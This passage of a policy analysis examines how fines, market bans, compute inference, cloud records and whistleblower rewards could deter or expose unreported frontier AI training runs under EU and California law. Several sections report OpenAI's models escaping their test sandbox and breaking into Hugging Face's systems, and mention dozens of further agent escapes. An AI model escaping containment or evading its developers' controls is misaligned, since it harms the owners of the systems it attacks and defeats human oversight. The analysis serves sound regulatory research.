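The table also assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum fine, which the Act doesn't require. If the developer expected to be fined only a third of the maximum, or $200 million, the fine could not deter it from seeking a $400 million gain. Delay also weakens the deterrent. At a 10 percent discount rate, a $600 million fine due in four years is worth about $410 million today, so it would deter the developer only if discovery seemed almost certain. Revenue growth may offset the delay, because the cap depends on turnover in the "preceding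 financial year". If that means the year before the Commission's decision, and revenue has tripled by then, the cap will have tripled too.

For a small company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum European fine is €15 million. That is 15 percent of its annual sales, five times the share a large company faces. But the fine may still be less than the gain from a successful hidden run, and a start-up may not have the money to pay it. Under California's law, the same company would face no fine.

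### Sanctions larger than fines

A regulator that can keep a product off the market has a stronger threat. Suppose the developer in the example makes a fifth of its sales in the EU. If the Commission shut it out for three months, it would lose $1 billion in sales. If half of that were profit, the total penalty would rise from $600 million to $1.1 billion, and the required probability of detection would fall from 67 to 36 percent.

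This calculation assumes that the company sells the model it concealed, or that the Commission's measures also apply to its other products. If the company used the hidden model only to write code and design its successor, a ban on selling that model in Europe would cost it nothing. A ban would also hurt European customers, which might make the Commission reluctant to impose one.

Governments can force a developer to withdraw a leading model, as the United States has already done. On 12 June 2026, according to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. For the example developer, a 19-day withdrawal of models that bring in half its revenue would mean about $520 million in lost sales, nearly as much as the maximum European fine.

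However, the government acted against models it knew about, so the withdrawal did not punish concealment. It shows that the government can withdraw known products, but gives little evidence about whether it can find hidden ones. A developer might even see a reason to conceal its models. If reporting a model makes it easier for the government to withdraw it, a larger penalty increases what the developer gains by not reporting.

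California may gain a comparable power. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and that companies undergo independent testing both during and after training. Testing during training would be more directly relevant to unreported runs, because someone outside the company would have to know about the run. The recommendations would still need legislation.

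Holding executives personally liable could add to the deterrent effect of fines. The company pays a fine, while the executive who decides to hide a run may benefit from the model's success and leave before anyone discovers it. The threat of prison could also deter managers whose company can't pay its fines. But SB 53 creates no criminal offence and no separate penalty for executives, and Article 101 directs its fines at the providers of models. General criminal law can still apply. An executive who knowingly lies to American federal investigators about a material fact may commit a crime, but only if the investigators ask. Making it a crime to leave a run unreported would allow prosecution of executives who were never questioned, but it would also risk prosecuting people who misread complicated rules about what compute to count.

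Loss of investors' trust could outweigh all the other penalties. If the example company is worth $200 billion, a 1 percent fall in its value costs shareholders $2 billion, more than three times the maximum European fine. Adding that loss to the fine would lower the necessary detection probability to about 15 percent. The 1 percent fall is only a guess about how investors would react. They might sell because they no longer trusted the company's statements, or they might decide that a secret model ahead of its rivals was good news. There seems to be no public case of an unreported run that would settle the question.

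### When silence is lawful

Companies don't have to report some large runs, and penalties can't deter them from legally leaving those runs unreported. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models had crossed California's threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, though it expected other major companies to follow soon. It noted that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the threshold, even though US government testing had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

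Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has reportedly said that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, some of the most capable models fall outside the definition on which California's duties depend. The available evidence makes his statement plausible but doesn't confirm it. According to a note by the writer Ethan Mollick, which Willison reproduces, Anthropic said that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was below 10²⁶ FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. But the company added that future models would be much bigger, so the note doesn't show whether the 2026 models are above or below that threshold.

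McCandlish's figure could also be too low if it covers only pre-training, because California counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes to an earlier model. To check the claim, outsiders would need records of the compute used at every stage, and the company holds them.

A model just below 10²⁶ FLOP would still be well above the European threshold. If Anthropic sold it in Europe, the notification rule would normally apply, but California would not require a release report for it. Training one larger model would make Anthropic a "frontier developer" in California, but most of the duties would still apply only to its models above 10²⁶ FLOP. California's law encourages, but does not require, developers to report critical incidents involving other models.

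The European rules have a different gap. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before a company places them on the market. A company could therefore train a model far above 10²⁵ FLOP, keep it for its own researchers, and argue that it had no obligations to the Commission. The argument is weak if the company planned from the start to sell the model in Europe, since the duty to notify can begin before release. But the Commission would have to show that intent, and the company could say it hadn't decided whether to sell the model there.

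California does better here on paper, because the quarterly summaries it requires cover internal use. But they cover only "any assessment" of the risk, so a company that never assessed a secret model would have nothing to summarise. The company might be violating its own framework, but the state would have to learn that the model existed before it could act. The law asks the state's Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify which developers and models the law covers, as part of recommendations due each year from 2027.

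In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains why the company didn't legally have to tell California. Three of the four kinds of critical incident in the state's SB 53 require actual injury, death or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but excludes behaviour during a test designed to elicit it.

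A state official told a legislative hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public learned the details because OpenAI chose to disclose them and gave outside investigators limited access. KQED pointed out that other developers' silence didn't mean they had avoided such failures. Similarly, a regulator that receives no reports of large runs can't tell whether a company had nothing to report, had a run but no duty to report it, or broke the law.

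### The enforcement record

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have penalised a developer for failing to report a training run, although there could have been a confidential case. The absence of known penalties is weak evidence that companies are complying, because the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months and the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect. California's law has been in force for eleven months but doesn't require companies to report a run as such.

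Officials are unsure how well companies follow even their existing duties. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", as Mission Local reported. Attorney General Rob Bonta said in December that his office was monitoring compliance, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

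The most prominent state case so far relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation of the unfair competition law, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged conduct. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of AI agents escaping its control but had made only 27 public.

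If the court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the civil penalties would total $400,000. Matching the $400 million gain in the running example would take 160,000 violations by one company, or 80,000 by each of two. The total OpenAI would have to pay therefore depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation and whether it orders the company to give up profits. Such an order would move a company from the third column of the table to the fourth, though state fines alone would still require almost certain detection.

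An OpenAI spokesperson said that California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The case concerns accidents and public statements about safety, so even a complete victory for the state would not establish what happens to a company that hides a training run.

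California legislators are considering a bill that would come closer to making companies account for how they use their chips. Introduced on 7 December by Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker, it would require the leading developers to report every month on their most advanced models, including how much computing power went to safety work and how much to advancing capabilities. Independent evaluators would verify the reports, Focal News writes. The bill would also limit the share of computing power that companies could devote to AI systems that build more capable successors. Becker said it would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, which he did not name, and that the cost of independent evaluation was still uncertain. If the bill passes, a lab it covers would probably have to falsify its monthly report to hide the training of an advanced model, whereas today it might only have to say nothing.

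## How likely is a hidden run to be discovered later?

The European fine deters the company in the running example only if the company puts its chance of being caught above 67 percent, or above 40 percent if it would also forfeit the gain. We can't tell from experience whether the real chance is close to either figure, because nobody has publicly caught a developer hiding a run, and any runs that stayed hidden haven't been counted. An estimate has to start from the evidence a large run leaves even without inspections: the model itself, and the bills, papers, court documents and accidents that come with building and using it.

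### Inferring compute from performance

A developer may expose a hidden run by releasing a model that is too good for the compute it declared. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could estimate compute from performance by using scaling laws, regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes. As compute grows, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, falls along a smooth curve. Loss in turn predicts scores on standard tests. A regulator can follow the chain backwards:

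1. Test the model and record its scores.
2. Estimate its loss, using other models for which developers have published both scores and loss.
3. Read off the scaling curve how much compute normally produces that loss.
4. Compare the result with the declared figure or, if the company never declared the model, with the reporting threshold.

The method needs no trade secrets, so a regulator could use it for spot checks on models that appear well below the threshold. But the third step magnifies errors in the estimated loss. Suppose, as a simplification, that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so that ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Compute is then proportional to loss raised to the power −20. A 1 percent error in the regulator's estimate of the loss changes its estimate of the compute by about 22 percent, a 5 percent error changes it by a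 factor of about 2.7, and a 12 percent error changes it almost tenfold.

### Why the inference is weak

Even with a perfect measurement of loss, a regulator could infer only how much compute other developers would have needed. A company with better algorithms needs less. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the start-up matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the compute. It used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Magic then used ten times as much, at a cost of about $4 million, to produce a model that would otherwise have cost more than $100 million, according to its scaling curves. At Magic's own cost per operation, $100 million buys about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator using an old curve would conclude that the company had used four times the European threshold, when it had used about a sixth of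 it. A regulator could also make the opposite mistake, because a developer with poor methods could cross the threshold and produce a model that looks too weak to have done so.

The regulator could keep redrawing its curve, but the data go out of date quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal loss figures, which competitors and regulators normally don't see, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

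The figures alone don't show how much of that came from extra compute. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pre-training, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then scaled up with computing power it already had. The commenter offers this as the default explanation, not as an established fact. If outsiders can't separate the effects of compute and methods when a company publishes its loss, a regulator working from test scores will find it even harder.

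Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, also makes it harder to infer a hidden run from a model's abilities. Microsoft AI (2026) acknowledges that distillation is a faster way to give a model abilities, though the company chose not to rely on it for its own reasoning model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model used as its teacher. If a model is surprisingly good, its developer may have a larger one it hasn't declared, or may only have used somebody else's as a teacher. The regulator would have to ask which model was the teacher. The itemised, auditable accounts that the paper recommends would record the answer, although a developer willing to omit a run could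 also omit a teacher.

Heavy training after pre-training weakens the inference further. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its capabilities index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If the two scales match, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals more than three and a half years of progress at the slower rate.

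Reinforcement learning makes compute estimates based on loss too low and those based on test scores too high. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so an estimate based on loss misses the compute used for it. An estimate based on test scores attributes the improvement from reinforcement learning to a much larger pre-training run.

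The results also depend on the choice of test. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures but not on a fourth, which was based on tests that allow a model only five attempts at a program and no outside tools. The acceleration also coincided with companies letting models compute for longer before they answer, which raises scores without any further training. A suspicious score is therefore a good reason to question a developer but weak evidence for a fine.

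### Products and private models

All of this requires a model that people outside the company can test. When a developer sells a model, customers, competitors and researchers examine it, and the regulator can buy access too. A company that sells one of the world's best models in Europe but has never notified the Commission would probably have to answer questions within weeks, though it could still dispute how much compute it used.

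A model used only by the company's own staff offers no such opening. The European Commission can demand extensive access to evaluate a model, including to its weights (parameters), its source code and the machines that host it, but it has to know which model to ask for. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a US agency approve frontier models much as regulators approve aircraft. It rates unauthorised training as a "shallow" problem, because large runs are hard to conceal, and unauthorised deployment, especially inside a company, as a "deep" one.

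Its optimism about training is less justified now. It relied partly on audits and identity checks of cloud customers, and partly on a rule in President Biden's since-revoked executive order that required owners of large data centres to report their location and capacity. The physical evidence remains. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that a frontier-scale data centre uses too much power and space to hide. But a run inside it could still go unnoticed. A site that serves millions of customers may be busy all year, and outsiders can't tell from its size what it was doing in a particular week.

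### Traces of ordinary business

Spending is more likely to reveal a hidden run at a small company than at a large one. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about $7 million for a run at the European threshold, and at Magic's cost per operation it would be nearer $25 million. The developer in the running example, with revenue of $20 billion a year, earns that much in three to eleven hours, so its accountants would see only a slightly larger computing bill. At a start-up, the same run could take up a large part of the year's budget, and investors would want to know what the money was spent on.

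Developers that rent their chips also leave records with the cloud provider, which they can't delete. Cloud providers already collect data on their customers' work for billing and to monitor performance. According to Erben and colleagues, long use of tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them would be evidence of a large training run. The evidence is less reliable if the developer and the cloud provider are close partners or parts of the same company. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission might need another government's help to obtain the records.

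Published research can reveal some details of how models were trained. Meta's paper on Llama 3.1 describes its hardware and training methods in such detail that Erben and colleagues use it as an example of what developers might submit to a regulator. Nobody would write such a paper about a hidden run, but small disclosures can together provide clues. For example, gw estimated that five or six months separated two of OpenAI's models, based on a public remark by co-founder Greg Brockman and the labels on the company's chart, both of which OpenAI had chosen to release. That is enough time for a run of the usual three or four months.

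Lawsuits can expose information a company hasn't released, because opponents can demand internal documents. For example, California's complaint against OpenAI alleged that the company had not disclosed most of its AI agents' escapes. A dispute over copyright or a former employee's contract could turn up an email about an undeclared model. But someone would have to sue over another matter, and the court would have to leave the document unsealed.

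A security incident could bring investigators in sooner. If an undeclared model broke into another company's systems, the victim would want to know what had attacked it, and the developer would have to identify the model or lie. *Certified Safe* predicts that incident investigations would also reveal neglected safety measures. But such investigations would uncover a hidden run only after something had gone wrong.

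### Longer and larger operations

Each of these traces may be unlikely to expose a run by itself, but a long project produces many of them. According to Erben and colleagues, developers usually begin planning 3 to 12 months before training starts, and the full run then takes 2 to 6 months. The whole project may therefore last 5 to 18 months. During that time, people order equipment, run smaller experiments, leave for other jobs and sometimes report what they know.

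Suppose that each person who knows about the run has a 0.05 percent chance each month of exposing it, by accident or on purpose. If 100 people know for three months, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is 1 − 0.9995³⁰⁰, or about 14 percent. If 300 people know for a year, it is about 84 percent. The monthly rate is invented, and the 84 percent figure is probably too high because colleagues who share loyalties and lawyers don't act independently. But the chance of exposure still grows with the number of people and the time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that the chance of detection by purpose-built monitoring also adds up over a run that lasts days or months.

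This works against small developers more than large ones. At 40 percent of peak speed, a run at the European threshold takes about 290 days on 1,000 H100s, 29 days on 10,000 and less than three days on 100,000. A company with enough chips could finish before most of its staff had heard of the project. But the company has to use the model to gain much from it. Once hundreds of engineers work with the model every day, or its abilities show up in the company's products, the number of people who could expose the run starts growing again.

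Rahman finds that a developer could spread a run over many small sites that each fall below monitoring thresholds, though this would cost more. The extra sites would also involve more landlords, suppliers and technicians, which would create other ways for the run to be discovered.

A hidden run seems more likely than not to be discovered within a few years if it produces a widely sold model well above the threshold. The chance may be far below the 40 percent that the European fine requires if the run is short, uses a large company's own chips, and produces a model that few people ever use. These estimates are judgements, and a developer deciding whether to hide a run would have to make the same ones with little more evidence.

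### What late discovery achieves

A regulator that discovers a run years later can still punish the developer if the law allows it and the evidence survives. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the European Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the offence or, if the offence is continuing or repeated, from the day it stops. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

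The time limit for fining a company could depend on whether failing to notify is a continuing offence. Suppose a company should have notified the Commission by 15 March 2027 and never did. If the offence was complete on that day, the Commission can't fine the company after March 2032 unless it has acted in the meantime. If the offence continues for as long as the company stays silent, the five years haven't begun. The regulation doesn't settle the question, and a company with a good lawyer would argue that the offence was complete on 15 March 2027. At the 15 percent yearly discovery rate in the earlier example, 44 percent of hidden runs would still be secret after five years.

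The Commission can restart the five-year period by requesting documents, requesting access to a model or opening proceedings. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time while the case is before the EU's Court of Justice. A document request in the fourth year would extend the period to the ninth, but the Commission would need some suspicion of a hidden run to make the request.

A regulator would also need evidence of how much compute the run used. The AI Act requires providers to document the compute, training time and energy used for their models, but a company that hid a run may never have done so, or may claim that the duty didn't apply to an internal model. The implementing regulation doesn't require developers to keep logs of what their chips did. Suppose investigators recover the model and find that it has 400 billion parameters. By the standard formula, it crossed the European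 threshold only if the developer trained it on more than about 4.2 trillion tokens, and the model file doesn't record that number. Investigators would have to reconstruct it from emails, data purchases or a cloud provider's invoices. A rule that developers keep training logs for at least ten years would match the longest period in which a regulator can ordinarily impose a fine.

Late discovery can also limit ongoing harm. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence of a violation looks sound at first sight, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. That would help if the company was selling the model, but not if criminals had already stolen it or the company had used it to build a successor.

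A hidden run may be discovered soon enough to punish the developer but much too late to prevent harm. At the same rate of 15 percent a year, the chance of discovery during a six-month run is only about 8 percent. *Certified Safe* notes that Boeing concealed what it knew about unsafe systems while regulators were certifying the 737 MAX. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion, but by then two crashes had killed 346 people.

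## How much can whistleblower rewards and protections add?

The people who work on a hidden run know about it from the start, while a regulator that waits for invoices, lawsuits or accidents to reveal it will usually learn of it after it has finished. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) surveys 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on some AI research and ranks whistleblowers first among ways to find secret projects. They need no new hardware and cost little. How much whistleblowers add depends on how many people know about the run, how many of those would speak, and what the regulator can do with a tip.

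### From a tip to a case

Suppose an engineer at a large developer notices that a training run has occupied several thousand chips for three weeks. The engineer probably doesn't know whether the company reported the run, because only a few lawyers and managers handle the filings. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially check what their employer has declared about their own work. The engineer could then check whether the run had been reported.

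The number of people with useful knowledge depends on where the run takes place. If the regulator already knows about the cluster, these people include the researchers, the managers who ordered the run and the staff who operate the machines. If the company also hides the cluster, builders, chip suppliers, and finance and procurement staff may know something too.

The engineer then needs a reason to speak and a way to do so without the employer noticing. An anonymous website or a lawyer may be enough in a domestic case. For employers that might monitor their staff's computers, Baker and colleagues propose sending all relevant employees on regular visits to an office that the inspectors control. If every visit is the same length, the employer can't tell who used theirs to report something.

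A tip gives the European Commission the suspicion it needs to request documents, and an engineer who names the cluster, the dates and the project can save investigators months. The Commission still needs job records, cloud invoices or a second witness to prove that the run crossed 10²⁵ FLOP.

An inspection soon after a tip may expose the person who sent it, especially if few people knew what was reported. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) treats this as a design problem in which reports should help an auditor choose targets without revealing whether any particular person made one. Random inspections are a simple way to provide cover. Suppose that in any month there is a 2 percent chance that someone reports a given company, and that the regulator inspects half of the companies it receives tips about and 5 percent of the rest. An inspected company could infer only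 a 17 percent chance that someone had reported it, whereas it would be certain if the regulator inspected only after tips.

### The arithmetic of many insiders

Let n be the number of people who know enough to expose a run. Let q now stand for the chance that any one of them, over the whole project, sends a tip that ends in a proven case. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

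1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each insider independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting a run, the chance that at least one reports it is about 18 percent with 10 insiders and about 64 percent with 50. It would take 26 insiders to reach the 40 percent needed for the European fine to deter a developer that forfeits its gain when caught, and 55 to reach the 67 percent needed if the developer keeps its gain.

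Large models involve far more people than that. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. With 287 insiders, the formula gives 99.7 percent, which is implausibly high.

One reason is that most contributors wouldn't know about the violation. A company could tell nearly everyone that it had reported the run, while only ten people knew it hadn't, which would bring the chance back to 18 percent. Showing employees the declarations would undo much of this secrecy.

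Colleagues' decisions also aren't independent, and loyalty varies between companies. Suppose staff at half of all developers are loyal and each have a 0.2 percent chance of exposing a run, while staff at the other half are discontented and each have a 3.8 percent chance. The average is still 2 percent per person, but the chance of discovery changes.

| Insiders who know | All staff at 2%, independent | Loyal staff | Discontented staff | Average of loyal and discontented |
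|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 2% | 32% | 17% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% | 86% | 48% |
| 287 | 99.7% | 44% | Almost 100% | 72% |

Even the last column overstates the deterrent, because a company has some idea whether its staff are loyal or discontented. The threat of whistleblowing therefore works best on companies that already have trouble keeping secrets. With 50 insiders, a company with loyal staff would estimate its risk at 10 percent and might hide the run, while a company with discontented staff would report it.

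The regulator can also limit the chance of a proven case. A 2 percent chance per insider might mean that each has a 10 percent chance of sending a tip and that the regulator turns one tip in five into a case. If the other four fail because the regulator has too few staff or can't demand the right records, further tips about the same run will probably fail too. The chance of a proven case then can't exceed 20 percent, however many people come forward.

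AI agents may reduce the number of insiders. If they cut the group from 50 people to 10, the formula's result would fall from 64 to 18 percent. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain as managers, data centre staff and overseers. They also suggest requiring developers to train AI agents that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A company could remove that training, but whoever removed it would become another potential witness. Scher points out that AI researchers are easier to copy and harder to find than human ones, but that monitoring them intensively raises fewer legal and ethical objections.

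### Thirty cases from other industries

Nobody has measured q for AI developers. Some of the most relevant evidence about what motivates insiders comes from *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each case, they filled in 58 fields using interviews, news reports and academic work, giving a range where the facts were unclear.

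At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about four fifths of those were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87 percent seemed to have a moral motive, often mixed with others, and at least a third held a grudge. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 percent of them, and 43 to 57 percent suffered career damage. Four people received death threats. At least 43 percent worried about retaliation before they spoke, and at least 40 percent doubted that anyone would act on what they reported.

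Whistleblowers' reports may come too late to stop a run in progress. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but a large training run typically lasts only two to six months. Half first reported to somebody inside the organisation, though at least 83 percent eventually reported outside it. An internal report about a hidden run would use up time and might warn the people hiding it.

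The sample can't be used to estimate how likely an insider is to speak, because it contains only people who did. To estimate q, researchers would also need to count the colleagues who knew and kept quiet. Beri and Baker acknowledge this, and also that the sample is small and favours famous cases. That bias towards fame probably explains why only 13 percent sought anonymity, since anonymous sources rarely become well known. Some direct evidence may come from California, where the Attorney General must begin publishing yearly summaries of whistleblower reports by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

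Money appeared as a motive in only 27 percent of the cases. This is weak evidence about whether rewards work, because only four of the 30 people used a legal procedure that could have paid them. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The experiments had mixed results on whether payment also weakens moral motives.

### What a reward is worth

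The usual model for rewards is the programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), people who volunteer original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million receive between 10 and 30 percent of the money.

The SEC's whistleblower programme has paid over $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher, but the annual amounts vary widely. Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Office of the Whistleblower Awards Over $60 Million to Whistleblowers* reports that the programme awarded more than $255 million to 47 people in fiscal year 2024 and just over $60 million to 48 in 2025. The law firm Outten & Golden puts the number of tips in 2025 at about 27,000. That is more than 500 for each person paid that year, although many awards relate to tips from earlier years.

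The SEC denied all 24 whistleblower claims in the first quarter of 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By August it had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people, according to Wang (2026) in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*. Those figures seem to conflict with Wang's title, since they imply an average award of about $3.5 million, compared with $1.3 million the year before.

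A percentage of California's maximum fine of $1 million would be a weak reward. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) puts median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, based on self-reported figures. The largest possible award, 30 percent of the fine, would be $300,000, or about six and a half months' pay. The smallest would be about two months' pay. Under the SEC's own terms the engineer would get nothing, because the fine would have to be more than $1 million.

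The engineer may also have a lot to lose. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in company stock in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Suppose an engineer sees an even chance of losing $2 million by reporting a run, and a 30 percent chance that the report leads to a fine. The engineer would need an award of about $3.3 million to break even. That requires a fine of about $11 million if the engineer receives 30 percent of it, or $33 million at 10 percent.

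The maximum European fine of $600 million in the running example would easily be large enough, but the AI Act doesn't give informants a share. A legislature that kept fines small could not make up for it by promising bigger rewards. If it paid $5 million for exposing a violation with a $1 million fine, a company and an employee could stage a violation and split the remaining $4 million. Beri and Baker therefore want the reward to stay below the sanction, and the sanction to exceed what the company expects to gain. They would raise the informant's share above 30 percent for AI unless the fines are large, because insiders may be giving up unusually lucrative careers.

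Rewards may also attract false accusations, which weaken deterrence only if they lead to wrongful fines. Paying only for tips that investigators independently confirm would limit the damage, but staff would still have to read every tip. Critics of the SEC's programme say that 30 to 50 employees handle the tens of thousands of tips it receives each year.

### Who has legal protection

Most leading American developers are headquartered in California. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identifies an older state law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, as the most important existing protection for their employees. The law forbids retaliation against workers who report a breach of any federal, state or local law to the government or within the company.

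SB 53 added protection for people who report catastrophic risks that involve no violation of law, but only if they are "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the boundary of that group unclear. An engineer who keeps a training cluster running could easily fall outside it. Early drafts also covered contractors, who often outnumber employees in the industry, but legislators narrowed the definition in September 2025, the San Francisco Public Press reported.

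Lawyers disagree about what a covered employee could win in court. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists damages, court orders and legal fees as remedies. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law lacks compensatory and punitive damages, and it predicts long disputes over what relief is available.

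The duty to notify a regulator of a very large run comes from European law, but many of the people who would know about an American company's run work in California. Section 1102.5 doesn't appear to protect them if they report a hidden run to the European Commission, because they would be reporting a breach of European law. SB 53's list of protected recipients also omits the Commission. The text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* names the state Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company.

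Trade secret law has a similar limit. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to report a suspected violation, but only if they tell a lawyer or a federal, state or local official. A court might interpret these laws generously, but an employee whose income is at risk can't rely on that.

People who work in the EU are better protected. European law requires confidential reporting channels and forbids retaliation, and the AI Act extends these protections to people who report breaches of the Act. The Commission's AI Office has its own channel for such reports, the first in the world to specialise in AI.

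The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. An employee would have to show only that the report contributed to the employer's retaliation, and could recover double the lost pay. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed it when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

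The Act would help less with a hidden run than its wide coverage suggests. No federal law currently requires developers to report large runs, so an employee would have to argue that the run was dangerous. The bill also applies only if the company failed to respond appropriately to the danger. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to remove that condition, because an employer could cite any response, however superficial, as a defence. They also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws, protect outside experts who test models, and specify that compensation includes company stock. Workers on visas need separate protection, because losing a job can force them to leave the country.

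Confidentiality agreements can silence people even when no court would enforce them. An early version of SB 53 banned company policies that prevent whistleblowing but didn't mention individual contracts. LawAI criticised this omission, and the final law covers both. The federal bill would stop an employer from enforcing an agreement against someone who had made a protected report. Gitau and colleagues would go further by forbidding employers to impose agreements that discourage reporting, as an SEC rule already does.

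None of these AI laws pays for tips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would reward people who report illegal exports of AI chips. The bill might help uncover a secret cluster of smuggled chips, but it would pay nothing to someone who reported an undeclared run on legally bought chips. Rahman proposes a similar programme for unauthorised training runs, and expects it to work especially well against runs spread over hundreds of sites.

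### Harsh penalties and interviews

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for slowing the most advanced AI work in the United States. One proposal would require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 70 percent, to serving outside customers. The paper suggests that interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify the split if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties, though the group would still prefer auditors with the same access as privileged employees. The group developed the proposals in about a week and offers no test of either verification method.

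Interviews could help because an employee can easily keep quiet about a run if nobody asks, but lying to a federal investigator may be a crime. If interviews raised the chance that each insider reveals the run from 2 to 10 percent, questioning all ten people who know about it would raise the chance of discovery from 18 to 65 percent. Scher describes a related measure, in which five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden work is under way.

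Those results depend on questioning the right people. If ten of a company's 1,000 technical staff know about a run and investigators interview 30 at random, they have a 26 percent chance of interviewing anyone who knows, and about a 3 percent chance of learning of the run. Interviewing the staff who schedule jobs on the cluster would work much better. A company might leave some of them off the list it provides, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking the list against research publications, social media and the usual size of such teams.

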